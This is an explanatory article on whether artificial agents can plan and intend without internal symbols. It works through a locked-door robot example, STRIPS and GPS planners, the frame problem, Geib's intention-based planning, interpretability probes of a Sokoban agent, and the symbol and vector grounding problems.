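# Planning and Intention Without Internal Symbols in Artificial Agents

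## What planning, intention and symbols are

Researchers in artificial intelligence mostly use "planning" to mean means-ends planning, which is choosing actions over more than one step because they bring about a wanted result or make it possible. An intention is the state that preserves such a choice, settling what the agent will do and guiding its later thinking and action. For the field's first few decades, most researchers built both out of symbols, which were internal expressions that a programmer had written to describe the world and that fixed rules could take apart and recombine. Whether an artificial agent can plan and intend without such expressions has been disputed since the 1980s. Neural networks, which nobody programs in this way, have if anything made the dispute harder to settle.

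Planning seems to need some internal description because a plan concerns a result that does not exist yet. The agent cannot see or touch that result, so something inside the agent apparently has to take its place. In 1994 the philosophers Clark and Toribio coined the term "representation-hungry" for tasks that are hard to explain without internal stand-ins, because what matters is absent or abstract. Schlosser, in *Embodied cognition and temporally extended agency*, argues that planning is representation-hungry for a further reason. An agent carries out a plan some time after making it, often in changed circumstances, so some state has to last from one moment to the other. People also fill in their plans piecemeal. Someone decides on a beach holiday in April and works out the place, dates and transport afterwards, which seems to call for a structure of sub-goals that the person can return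 to and extend. Schlosser argues that the existing accounts without representations all fail to explain planning, but does not offer this as a proof, since a better account might still turn up.

Even Kirsh (1991), who defended the use of concepts and representations in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, granted that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning or thought to control it. A more recent and stronger example comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets around a walled grid and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a type of network that plays Sokoban better than the agent MuZero, but without MuZero's explicit model of the environment or its procedure for searching that model. So either planning does not require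 internal descriptions, or the network formed some during training, or the network is not planning.

### The key and the door

A robot in room A must fetch a package from room B. The door between the rooms is locked, and the key is in room A.

Suppose the robot does whatever brings it closer to the package. It drives to the door and pushes against it until the battery runs out. Picking up the key would bring it no closer, and if the key lies by the far wall, fetching it would take the robot further away. The key is useful only because it opens the door, and opening the door is useful only because the package is on the other side. A robot that reacts only to the package takes neither connection into account. Its sensors cannot make up for this, since from room A they detect a closed door and no package.

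The failure shows that reacting only to the goal is not enough, but it does not yet show that the robot needs a description of the two rooms, let alone one made of symbols.

### Representations and symbols

Philosophers have no agreed definition of representation. Schlosser uses a minimal one, in which a representation is a "stand in" inside the agent, an internal state or process that is about something and can start and guide the agent's dealings with the world. If the robot's camera turns away from the key, but a state in its memory still marks the key's location and guides the robot there, that state represents where the key is. Planning uses both belief-like representations, which concern how things are (the door is locked), and desire-like ones, which concern how things are to be (the package is in room A).

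Something can carry information about a thing without representing it. Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermostat carries information about the temperature of a room, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* points out that neither represents these things, at least not in the relevant sense. Part of the difference is that a representation can be about something that did not cause it. This is important for plans, because they are about things that have not happened yet. Smoke is connected with fire because fire causes it, but the opening of the door cannot yet have caused anything in the robot. A state about the opening must therefore get its content in some other way.

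A symbol is a discrete internal token that rules combine according to its form, much as a speaker combines words in a sentence. The classic account comes from Newell and Simon's *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, the printed version of their 1975 Turing Award lecture. They define symbols as physical patterns that occur as components of larger structures called expressions. A symbol system also contains processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system, given the expression, can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. For the robot, IN(key, roomA) would be such an expression. The token "key" doesn't resemble a key, and "K7" would work as well. The arrangement of the tokens matters, because IN(roomA, key) contains the same tokens but means that the room is in the key, and a rule can distinguish the two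 expressions by their form alone. Newell and Simon also proposed that a system of this kind is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action.

Their notion of designation is very broad. A floor plan in the robot's memory would also let the robot behave in ways that depend on the key, but the plan is not an expression. So the rule-governed combination of parts, rather than the link to an object, separates symbols from other representations.

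A non-symbolic representation is an internal stand-in without tokens of that sort. One example is a grid of numbers in which each cell corresponds to a patch of floor and holds the likelihood that the key is there. Neighbouring cells stand for neighbouring patches, and this correspondence makes the grid useful without any grammar. The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn called a mental representation quasi-pictorial if each of its parts corresponds to a part of the thing represented and the relative distances between the parts are preserved. The distance between two parts can be the number of computational steps needed to bring those pieces of stored information together, so a computer can hold a map without anything map-shaped in its circuits. Many writers distinguish pictures from sentences by saying that pictures represent through properties that vary by degrees, while a thought is either about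 Elvis or not. That is a helpful rule of thumb, but the robot's grid doesn't fit it neatly because its cells are separate.

The problem of grounding is to explain what connects either sort of state to the actual key. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) recounts that Stevan Harnad hoped to solve it by basing symbols on representations that resemble sensory input and on detectors for categories of objects.

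### Intention and intentionality

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) starts from three uses of the word. A person can intend to finish an article by the end of the month, can type with the further intention of writing its first sentence, and can type the words intentionally. Donald Davidson at first hoped to account for intention with only the last two, which he explained by the agent's desires and beliefs. He changed his mind because of cases of pure intending, in which someone intends to write a book review, for example, but has not even opened the book. Most philosophers have since treated intention as a state of mind in its own right. A minority, following Elizabeth Anscombe, still take intending to be an early stage of acting.

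An intention differs from a strong desire because it involves commitment, which means that the agent doesn't reconsider it without good reason. Desires come and go, and some persist even when the agent has every reason to drop them. Drawing on Michael Bratman's theory of intentions as plans, Schlosser observes that someone who gets up early to catch a plane does not go through the case for travelling again at each step. The robot's intention to fetch the package would have to persist during the trip to the far wall, as the robot moves away from everything it is supposed to be after.

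Intentionality is different from intention. It is the philosophical term for aboutness, the power to be about something or to stand for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, the name "Fido" has it, and so do beliefs, hopes and loves. A belief that the key is in room A is about the key, but it is not an intention. Intentions have intentionality, but so does nearly everything else in the mind. Finding a state in a machine that is about the key is therefore not enough to show that the machine has an intention.

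### How a neural network encodes a situation

A neural network consists of simple units connected by weighted links. Each unit multiplies the activations of the units that feed into it by the weights of the links and adds up the results, and the sum determines how active it becomes. The activations of many units at one moment form a list of numbers, or vector, and the vector that encodes a situation is the network's latent state. In the Sokoban agent, each of three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of an eight-by-eight board, or 2,048 numbers per layer. What these numbers stand for is determined by training, in which a learning algorithm gradually adjusts the weights, and not by a programmer. A language model is trained to predict text. It receives a passage and assigns probabilities to the next word or part of a word, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual continuation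 more probable. This training usually uses trillions of words or parts of words, according to *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025). An agent can also be trained by reward, where the algorithm makes actions more likely if they tended to lead to a higher score. The Sokoban agent learned this way over 250 million steps of play. It is model-free, meaning that its designers gave it no planning procedure and no separate means of predicting what follows from an action.

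### Three claims that get confused

Somebody who holds that machines can plan without symbols may mean any of three things.

The boldest view is that planning needs no internal representation. On this view, behaviour that looks planned comes from the agent's dispositions and what its surroundings offer at each moment. Philosophers usually treat this as methodological advice to look for explanations that do not mention representations, and only sometimes as a denial that representations exist.

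A more cautious claim is that planning needs representations, but that these can be maps, images or patterns of activity. On this view, the robot needs something that stands in for the key and the door, but this need not be structured like a sentence.

A trained network may also contain structures that function as symbols, although nobody put them there and the network's numbers look nothing like expressions. Suppose that a network had one vector for each thing and each place, and encoded a situation by adding the vectors. Because addition ignores order, "key in room A, package in room B" would produce the same vector as "package in room A, key in room B", and a robot using that vector could not tell which room held the key. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that networks avoid this problem by binding each element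 to its position, through a kind of multiplication of the two vectors, before adding the results. They print one sentence as both a tree of words and a column of decimals, and argue that the decimals can contain the structure of the tree.

Evidence for one of these claims is often cited to support another. The best-known case is Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots in the 1980s that continually consulted their sensors instead of a central model of the world. Brooks rejected the field's traditional schemes of representation and explicit representations of goals, but critics thought he opposed all representation. A historical study with the same title as Brooks's paper, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his reply: "There can, however, be representations which are partial models of the world." The robots are therefore weaker support for the boldest claim than their reputation suggests,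 though the refusal to represent goals explicitly bears directly on planning.

A neural network may acquire descriptions that no one wrote into it, so it is a similar mistake to conclude that it has none because its programmers supplied none. Finding out requires looking inside the network. Bush and colleagues did this for the Sokoban agent using probes, simple classifiers trained to read a given piece of information from the network's activity. The probes recovered the direction in which the agent would later push a box off a given square. The researchers then changed that activity, a method known as intervention, and could steer the agent's behaviour. The claim that there is no representation therefore looks false, at least for this agent. But the result does not show whether the agent uses maps or symbols, because a probe could recover the direction of a push from either. If anything,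 the representation resembles a map, since the information about each square sits at the matching position in the network.

McCoy and colleagues have more direct evidence of symbol-like structure. They replaced the vectors that a network produces with vectors computed from an explicit formula for elements and positions, and the network's behaviour hardly changed. They could also edit the network's encoding of a sentence. When they moved "clever" from the subject's position to the object's in the encoding of a sentence about a clever doctor helping a lawyer, the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. They found this kind of structure in seven language models. This is strong evidence about how networks encode their inputs, but McCoy and colleagues say clearly that they did not study the processes that operate on those encodings. Their tasks were also ones that a short symbolic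 program could perform perfectly. The result therefore leaves open whether a network uses the same structure to work out a sequence of actions.

Behaviour alone does not settle whether a system uses symbols. The ability to combine familiar parts in new ways used to count as a sign of symbols, but networks can now do this to a considerable extent. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that such abilities no longer show that a mind uses symbols. The abilities do not rule symbols out either, because a network might implement a traditional symbol system or work in a wholly different way. Griffiths and colleagues expect the truth to lie somewhere in between. The answer may also vary within a single network. *Intro to the Symposium*, by Sprevak and Fallon,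 summarises Fintan Mallory's position that the representations inside a language model need not all have the same format.

### The working parts of a plan

Older definitions of planning in machine learning took it for granted that the agent has an explicit world model, an internal means of predicting what follows from an action. Bush and colleagues needed a definition that would not exclude their agent from the start. On theirs, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts, whatever the machinery that does the predicting. An agent that also holds an intention has to do somewhat more, and it helps to take the whole into smaller pieces:

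- a goal, here the package in room A;
- states about the world, such as where the key is and whether the door is locked;
- links from actions to results, including what an action requires before it can work;
- a way to choose among sequences of actions, since most of the things the robot could do first lead nowhere;
- commitment, which keeps the robot on its course while nothing it senses has any obvious connection with the package;
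- a check on success, so that it stops when the package has arrived and tries something else when the key does not fit.

An agent can have some of these parts without the others. A machine that made a new plan at every step, and kept nothing from the previous step, could meet all three of Bush and colleagues' conditions and still have no commitment. If a machine instead kept one goal for a week without knowing how its actions affected that goal, it would have commitment of a sort but no plan. A part can also belong to the designer rather than the agent. If an engineer works out in advance that keys open doors and builds a robot to pick up any key it meets, the engineer has made the link between the key and the door, not the robot.

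An intention's condition of satisfaction is the state of affairs that would fulfil it. This condition can be met by accident, which complicates the check on success. A man who intends to skip breakfast but misses it because he forgot about it has done what he intended, though not intentionally. Likewise, if a passer-by unlocks the door and hands the robot the package, the robot's goal is met, but not because of its plan.

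## How symbolic systems plan, and where they fall short

In 1957 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw created the General Problem Solver (GPS), the first program to separate its knowledge of a problem from its method of solving problems. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *GPS* describes the hope that one program could solve any problem that was suitably described. In practice, the user listed the objects and the operations on them, and GPS searched for a sequence of operations that led to the goal.

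GPS used means-ends analysis. The program compares the current state with the goal and picks the largest difference, according to a ranking the user supplies. It then looks for an operator that reduces this difference. An operator is a symbolic description of an action by the conditions it needs and the changes it makes. If the conditions hold, the program applies the operator and compares again. If some are missing, the program makes them subgoals and pursues each in the same way as the original goal. Newell and Simon report that many of the ideas for GPS came from records of people thinking aloud while solving problems.

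The robot that pushed against the locked door had only one difference to reduce, its distance from the package. Means-ends analysis treats the locked door as a separate problem, which the key helps solve.

### STRIPS and the locked door

Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, adapted the method to a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. A simple list or table can usually describe the state of a puzzle, but a robot's model has to cover the robot's position, many objects and their attributes, and the walls and open spaces. STRIPS therefore describes the world in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their relations. Each operator has preconditions, which must follow from the model before the operator applies. It also has a delete list of statements that may no longer be true after the action, and an add list of statements that become true. Applying an operator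 during planning only turns one model into another, and a separate routine drives the motors later if the operator ends up in the plan.

Four operators are enough for the key and the door, with x and y standing for rooms:

| Operator | Preconditions | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| take(key) | IN(robot, roomA), IN(key, roomA) | IN(key, roomA) | HOLDING(key) |
| unlock(door) | IN(robot, roomA), HOLDING(key), LOCKED(door) | LOCKED(door) | UNLOCKED(door) |
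| go(x, y) | IN(robot, x), UNLOCKED(door) | IN(robot, x) | IN(robot, y) |
| carry(package, x, y) | IN(robot, x), IN(package, x), UNLOCKED(door) | IN(robot, x), IN(package, x) | IN(robot, y), IN(package, y) |

The robot has a clip for the key, so its gripper stays free. Without the clip, the carry action would also require an empty gripper, and the plan would need an extra step to put the key down.

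At the start the model contains IN(robot, roomA), IN(key, roomA), IN(package, roomB) and LOCKED(door). The goal is IN(package, roomA), and the chain runs backwards from there:

1. Only carry can change the package's location, so the planner selects carry(package, roomB, roomA). The package is in room B, as this requires, but the robot is not, and the door is locked.
2. To get the robot into room B, the planner selects go(roomA, roomB). The robot is in room A, so the only missing condition is an unlocked door.
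3. Only unlock(door) adds UNLOCKED(door). The robot is on the right side of the door but does not have the key.
4. The operator take(key) adds HOLDING(key), and both of its preconditions already hold.

Read from the bottom up, the plan is to take the key, unlock the door, go to room B and carry the package back. In its second step, the planner could also have tried carry, because carrying the package into room B would bring the robot there too. But that requires the package to be in room A already, which is the original goal, so the planner has to recognise that this branch is circular and drop it.

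STRIPS combines this backward chaining with a forward search. As soon as an operator's preconditions hold, it applies the operator to the model and checks the next unmet goal against the result. It finds differences by trying to prove the goal from the model with a general theorem prover, then using the unfinished proof to identify what is missing. Because the prover might otherwise keep running without finding an answer, STRIPS limits the prover's effort in advance.

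STRIPS can also leave details of a plan open. In Nilsson and Fikes's example, a robot has to push object B to a new place and move object C away from its current location. STRIPS first plans to push C to an unspecified place. When it then plans how to push B, it chooses B's location as that place, because pushing C there puts the robot where it needs to be to push B. This is a small version of the piecemeal planning that Schlosser finds in people.

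### Necessary, sufficient, or both

Newell and Simon based their physical symbol system hypothesis partly on evidence from GPS and its successors. The hypothesis is that a symbol system has the "necessary and sufficient means" for general intelligent action. The sufficiency claim is that any large enough symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. The necessity claim is that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system. By general intelligence they meant the scope of human action, within some limits of speed and complexity.

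Newell and Simon presented the hypothesis as an empirical one, comparable to the doctrine that all living things consist of cells. As evidence for sufficiency, they cited the growing number of tasks that symbolic programs could perform. For necessity, they cited psychology, where symbolic models seemed to explain how people solve problems, and the absence of any rival explanation as specific as a program. They argued that behaviourism and Gestalt psychology had not shown how their mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks. This was a reasonable point in 1975, but it would no longer support the hypothesis once a rival explanation appeared.

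A machine that planned without symbols would challenge only the claim that symbols are necessary, since symbols could still be one good way to plan. Newell and Simon made that claim about general intelligence, so a machine that planned well in Sokoban without symbols but could do nothing else would not refute it. It would, however, undermine the more modest claim that planning needs symbols.

A defender might also reply that the machine does have symbols and that analysis will find them. Those symbols would have to meet Newell and Simon's conditions, which require more than parts arranged in positions. A symbol must be able to designate any expression, expressions must last until something explicitly changes or deletes them, and the system must be able to hold an essentially unlimited number of them. McCoy and colleagues found sentence encodings with symbol-like structure in language models,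 but that structure alone does not meet these conditions.

### What symbolic planners do well

The operators for the key and the door do not mention fetching, so the planner can use them for goals that nobody had in mind when writing them. Suppose the package is in room A and belongs in room B. From the same table, the planner now produces a three-step plan: take the key, unlock the door, carry the package through. The programmer changes only the goal and the starting statements. A robot with a built-in habit of picking up keys would need new programming for most new goals.

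The plans are also easy to check. Anyone can start from the initial statements, confirm that each operator's preconditions hold before applying it, and see whether the goal is among the final statements. The plan contains the reason for each step. The robot takes the key because unlock requires HOLDING(key), and an engineer can read this from the plan without running experiments on the robot.

Some planning algorithms also have guarantees. An algorithm is sound if every plan it returns would achieve the goal, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. John Pollock's *Goal Regression* gives procedures for planning backwards from a goal that are provably sound and complete, and that can handle simultaneous actions and actions that create or destroy objects. These guarantees are strong, but they apply only to the planner's description of the world. If the lock has rusted and no operator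 mentions rust, a sound planner can return a plan that is correct according to its description but doesn't open the door. A complete planner may also take too long to be useful.

### The frame problem

Before STRIPS, Cordell Green treated all of planning as proof. Green's system contained a logical statement of what each action changes, and it derived a plan by proving that some state satisfies the goal. But the logic has no built-in assumption that everything else stays the same. A statement that the robot moves from one place to another does not imply anything about where the package is afterwards. Green therefore needed more axioms to state what each action leaves unchanged, and Nilsson and Fikes complained that the prover might have to show after every move that an object had not shifted.

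Because most actions do not affect most properties, M actions and N properties generally require almost M times N of these "frame axioms", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. The key-and-door task has four actions and, on one way of counting, five properties: the locations of the robot, the key and the package, whether the robot holds the key, and whether the door is locked. The action changes the property in six of the 20 action-property pairs, and each of the other 14 needs an axiom for no change. A task with 50 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 50,000 axioms.

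STRIPS avoids this by convention. Whatever an operator does not delete stays in the model, and a mechanism outside the logic does the updating. This works well if the delete lists are right. If the programmer forgot to put IN(key, roomA) on the delete list of take(key), the model would show the key as both on the floor and in the clip. Statements that follow from other statements need extra care. If the model records that two boxes are next to each other, and the robot pushes one of them away, that statement must also be deleted, although the push operator does not list it. Nilsson and Fikes handled this by linking each derived statement to the basic ones that support it.

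Later work built a similar assumption into logic itself, as a default that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. But many philosophers see a wider problem behind the technical one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people seem to decide based on what is relevant without first considering everything that is not, and it is hard to explain how. STRIPS does not explain this, because its programmer has already decided that the robot's world consists of two rooms, a key, a door and a package, and has left out the colour of the walls. STRIPS cannot detect when something outside that list starts to matter.

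### Operators, surprises and search

The same programmer also wrote the operators. This time the connection between the key and the door is inside the robot, but the robot did not discover it. The robot only combined four pieces of knowledge that somebody else had supplied. Newell and Simon acknowledged this gap, writing that how a system could construct a suitable space of states and moves for a new situation was still on the frontier of research.

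The world can also change between planning and acting. STRIPS makes the complete plan first, and a second program, PLANEX, carries it out. If somebody takes the key in the meantime, the plan is useless, and if somebody unlocks the door, half of it is unnecessary. The RAP system, built by James Firby in the 1980s, interleaved planning with action but still relied on its internal model, and Firby admitted that the model could stop matching the world. Such a robot might try to lift a rock that is plainly fixed to the ground because its model does not include that fact.

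The number of possible plans also grows exponentially with their length. If ten actions are possible at every step, there are 10,000 sequences of four steps and 100 billion billion sequences of twenty. Newell and Simon concluded that any real symbol system must search selectively, using rules of thumb. In chess, their example, it is easy to recognise checkmate and generate legal moves, but nobody had a procedure that generated only winning moves. Working backwards from differences helps a great deal, because the planner ignores actions with no bearing on the goal, but GPS still had too many possibilities to search on anything much like a real-world problem.

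These difficulties do not refute the sufficiency claim, which concerns what symbol systems could be organised to do. A defender can always say that the right organisation has not been found. Still, most of the difficulties arise because a symbolic planner can use only the information in its description of the world, and a description detailed enough for the real world takes a lot of work to write, update and search.

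### Geib's case against preconditions

Working within symbolic AI, Geib (1992) argued in *Intentions in Means-End Planning* that planners should drop preconditions altogether, though these are a central part of how such systems describe actions. The argument starts with block B on top of block A. Told to pick up A, most planners first move B to the table, because their pick-up operator requires that nothing is on the block. A person might do that too, but might also lift both blocks together or pull A out from under B. In the last two cases, the action succeeds even though its supposed precondition is false.

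A programmer could try to repair the list of preconditions, but Geib held that no list would be right for every use. Suppose that an "unstack" action consists of grasping a block, lifting it off another, moving it to the table and letting go. An agent that only wants to clear the lower block has achieved its goal after the lift, so it doesn't need the conditions for the remaining steps to hold. An action's preconditions therefore depend on what the agent is using it for, and a programmer who writes a fixed list has to assume one purpose.

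Geib's own planner, ItPlanS, instead has explicit intentions, which can be positive (committing the agent to do something) or negative (committing it not to do something, such as break objects). An agent that does not care what happens to block B can pick up A in any of the three ways. A negative intention against breakage rules out pulling A out and allows lifting both blocks only with care.

ItPlanS finds its first unsatisfied positive intention and breaks it down into smaller ones until it reaches an action it can perform directly. It simulates that action in a small model that contains only the relevant objects and is rebuilt each time from the current state of the world. If the result would violate a negative intention, ItPlanS looks for the circumstance responsible and removes it first. Otherwise it performs the action and repeats the process. Some intentions stay in force after the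 agent has achieved them. For example, an agent carrying an object home still intends to hold it, so if the object slips, the agent stops and picks it up again.

Since nothing prevents the agent from trying an action at a bad time, it needs a way to recover from failure. Geib distinguished replanning, where the agent looks for another method, from repair, where it removes the obstacle and tries the same method again. John McCarthy's standard example of an unforeseen obstacle was a potato in a car's tailpipe. A driver who checked for every possible obstacle might never start the car, and even with the potato there, the engine might start and blow it out. ItPlanS therefore tries the action first and checks its list of known causes of failure only afterwards.

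On this approach, the robot in room A could drive to the door, find that it does not open, look up the usual causes and only then go for the key. This wastes a little time but does no harm. In Sokoban, where some mistakes are final, the same policy could be ruinous, and the agent would need to look further ahead. Geib acknowledged that ItPlanS does little lookahead. It would try to pick something up with its hands full, and it would repeat a failed basic action without limit. The system is less convincing than the argument about the blocks, both because of these failures and because Geib had used it in only two simplified domains and the work, a dissertation proposal, left measuring its performance for later.

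ItPlanS dropped preconditions but still used symbols. Its rules for predicting the results of an action look much like STRIPS operators. They even have conditions, although these determine what the action will do, not whether the agent may try it. A person still has to write the rules, the breakdown of each intention and the lists of likely causes of failure. But Geib remarked that a single "black box" that predicted the next state of the world could replace all the rules about results, and this remark does not require the box to contain symbols.

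### How defenders of symbolic planning reply

Defenders of more conventional planners had answers to several of these complaints. The obvious answer to a changing world is to replan, and even the STRIPS project had a version of this that took less computation. Its PLANEX system kept a table of the intermediate states that a successful plan would pass through. It searched the table backwards from the goal for a state that matched the actual situation and continued from there. If a passer-by had unlocked the door, the robot could skip the steps that used the key. Geib objected that the table contains only the stages of a plan that goes well, so it doesn't help if the key snaps off in the lock. That is true, but a planner can then start again from the new state, provided that its operators cover broken keys. Other systems avoided long plans by deciding on one action at a time. The Procedural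 Reasoning System, an early belief-desire-intention system, did this while also keeping a record of its intentions.

Having the machine learn operators saves people the labour of writing them. Nilsson and Fikes suggested turning a solved problem into a new operator with blanks in place of the particular objects, and the STRIPS group later did so. After fetching one package, the robot could have a single operator for fetching anything from behind a locked door. This shortens later searches but adds no knowledge about keys, because the new operator only combines old ones. Geib also pointed out that a combination made for one goal can be an inefficient way to reach another. Learning the basic symbols from experience is harder, and later researchers took this up by starting from a robot's skills.

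Layered robots divide the work between a symbolic layer, which chooses goals and makes plans, and a lower layer, which handles movement and reacts to what the sensors detect. The planner then doesn't have to specify how the gripper should approach the key. *DiPRA* (2009) describes a layered agent that was tested as a simulated thief, which had to find a treasure in a 19-room house while avoiding guards. Its plans activate sequences of sensorimotor schemas, which are small control programs for particular kinds of action, and the schemas adjust the details as the situation changes. In the simulation, the agent did clearly better than versions without the intentional layer.

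The paper also criticises earlier layered systems because programmers defined their symbols in advance. In DiPRA, the upper layer's beliefs track how active the schemas are, so they change when the agent's interaction with its surroundings changes. A belief about the treasure thus depends partly on what the thief can do and expects to perceive, and not only on a statement written by a programmer.

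## How internal states come to be about the world

Nothing in a STRIPS plan ties the token "door" to the door in front of the robot. An engineer could keep every token but read room A as an open folder on a computer, room B as a protected folder, the key as a password and the package as a file. The plan would then be to take the password, unlock the folder, go in and bring the file back. The operators fit this reading about as well as the original, and the planner runs the same way under either. What makes the token about this door, apart from the engineer's reading of it?

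### A dictionary with nothing but words

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem and gave it its classic statement in 1990. A symbol system's rules operate only on the form of its tokens. People can interpret the tokens as describing something, and can do so consistently if the system is a good one, but the rules don't use that interpretation. The tokens therefore get their meaning from readers, as the words in a book do. A person's thoughts need no reader to give them meaning, so Harnad concluded that thinking cannot consist only of manipulating symbols. This part of his argument follows John Searle, who held that no program understands anything merely by following rules for symbols.

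Defining the tokens does not help if the definitions consist of more tokens. Harnad gives the example of a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Someone who already speaks another language might just manage to learn Chinese from it, as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts, by using what they know about the world and about what people tend to write. Someone with no first language would look up one meaningless string and find only more meaningless strings, however long they continued. Harnad thought that adding all of Chinese literature would make no difference.

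A symbolic planner resembles the learner with no first language. Its programmer can add that a door is a barrier and that barriers block movement, which lets the planner draw more conclusions, but each addition is another expression. Harnad regarded the frame problem as a symptom of missing grounding. A program may describe a scene sensibly but fail to infer that a telephone still exists after somebody hangs up and leaves the room. When the programmer adds a rule to fix this, another such gap appears. Harnad's diagnosis is only partly convincing. With a camera, a robot could detect that the telephone is still there, but it would still need a way to determine which of the many things in view matter to its plan.

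### Symbols built on the senses

Harnad's remedy was to build symbols from sensory input. A door casts a pattern of light on the robot's camera, and the robot can keep a copy of that pattern, which Harnad called an iconic representation. The robot can compare copies to judge how alike two views are. Copies alone don't let it sort doors from other things, because a door looks different from every angle and some doors look much like panels or shutters. For that it needs a categorical representation, a detector that keeps only the features that distinguish doors from whatever the robot might confuse with them. The symbol is the name the robot gives to the detector's category, not the copy or the detector itself.

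Once some names are directly grounded, others can be grounded through descriptions that use them. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can identify a zebra at first sight. Harnad returned to this idea in *Vector Grounding?* (2023), reporting that around 1,000 directly grounded words would be enough to define all the others in a dictionary.

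Harnad's 1990 account covers perception but sets motor skills aside, assuming they would work in much the same way. This gap matters for planning because a locked door can look exactly like an unlocked one. They differ in what happens when the robot pushes, so LOCKED has to connect to action as well as sight. By 2023, Harnad was describing direct grounding as the capacity to recognise and manipulate a thing, which is closer to what the robot needs.

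### Whose meanings are they?

In 2005 the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi reviewed fifteen years of attempts to solve the symbol grounding problem and set a condition for any solution. The designer may give the agent senses, memory and computing power, but may not build in meanings or supply them later. Otherwise the solution assumes what it was supposed to explain. They examined eight proposals, including Harnad's, and judged that none met the condition.

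Harnad's proposal has a problem with how the detectors are learned. A neural network is supposed to learn them by receiving sensory patterns together with feedback about the right names. The person who provides that feedback already knows which patterns come from doors. Whether the robot ends up treating shutters as doors therefore depends on the teacher's idea of a door.

The robot could do without a teacher if it sorted surfaces by what happens when it pushes them. Some give way, a few give way once a key has turned in them, and most never move. The categories would then come from the robot's own interactions with its surroundings, and it would hardly matter if an engineer later labelled one of them "door". The engineer would still have chosen the sensors and, if the robot learns by reward, would have decided that getting into room B counts as success. On a strict reading of the condition,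 these choices may supply meaning from outside, since the robot responds to openings only because somebody wanted it to get through. But a reward for reaching room B does not specify what any of the robot's internal states stands for, and it seems harsh to count it as a violation.

In *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, Müller (2009) argues that anyone who takes the mind to be a digital computer has to accept innate meanings. If the mind computes over meaningful symbols, it had meanings from the start. If its symbols are meaningless, it does not yet have states about anything, and Müller holds that grounding a symbol requires such states. This last premise is the weak point. A child who deliberately attaches a word to a thing must already be thinking of the thing, but a training algorithm can strengthen a useful detector without thinking of anything.

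### Plans that work and states that mean something

An engineer and a philosopher may want different things from a solution. The engineer wants the robot's internal states to track the world closely enough for its plans to work. Suppose that a sensor in the lock sets LOCKED(door) whenever the bolt slides out, and that a motor routine turns the key whenever the plan calls for unlock(door). The token now changes with the door, and the robot can change the door by acting on the token. The interpretation involving folders and passwords no longer fits, because carrying out the plan moves a robot rather than opening folders. Harnad accepted that people may need nothing more from a machine. On this view, the grounding problem is a problem for explaining minds, and if ungrounded symbols produce the desired performance, there is no reason to insist that they mean anything in themselves.

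The philosopher asks whether LOCKED(door) means anything to the robot itself. The sensor in the lock does not settle this, since a thermostat has similar wiring. Harnad proposed a behavioural test of whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to, but granted that even a system that passed on a human scale might lack subjective meaning. He gave his answer in the title of a later reply to the philosopher John Campbell, *Sensorimotor Grounding of Words Is Necessary But Not Sufficient for Meaning*.

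Both questions remain when the symbols are removed. Harnad thought that a neural network escapes the symbol grounding problem as long as it is not used as a symbol system, and he was right about one difficulty. The robot's floor grid contains no arbitrary tokens that somebody must assign to objects, because the camera fills in the cells and their arrangement matches the floor. But the grid can be wrong or out of date, so tracking is still a problem, though a fairly ordinary one. It also remains open whether the grid means anything to the robot. By Harnad's own account, an icon does not mean its object any more than a camera image does. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) notes that several writers have extended the grounding problem to other forms of representation. Peter Wallis tried to avoid the problem by having an agent plan with behaviours instead of descriptions.

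### The vector grounding problem

A language model trained only on text receives no input from a camera. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask whether such a model's vectors can be about anything outside language. They illustrate the reason for doubt with a thought experiment adapted from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Its replies about coconuts may satisfy them, but it does not know that the signals refer to anything, and any meaning in the replies seems to come from the castaways.

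Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five things that researchers have called grounding. Applied to the word "door", they are:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word to |
|---|---|
| Referential | doors |
| Sensorimotor | stored sights of doors and movements for opening them |
| Relational | other words, such as "room", "lock" and "open" |
| Communicative | what the other person in a conversation means by "door" |
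| Epistemic | entries about doors in a store of knowledge |

They hold that only referential grounding connects representations to the world rather than to other representations. Stored sights are representations too, so Harnad's remedy doesn't explain what makes a stored sight about doors. A conversation partner's meanings and the entries in a database need the same explanation. Relations among words raise a different problem, because indefinitely many consistent networks of relations are possible and something must determine which one fits this world. The robot's operators are a small example, since they described a password and a folder just as well. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) disagrees and allows that meanings may be grounded in other symbols.

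They use another thought experiment to argue that richer data would not be enough. Implants record everything that millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would link the word "door" to sights, sounds and movements in great detail. But it would still have learned from recordings of other people's lives, without its own direct contact with the world, much as a language model learns from text other people wrote.

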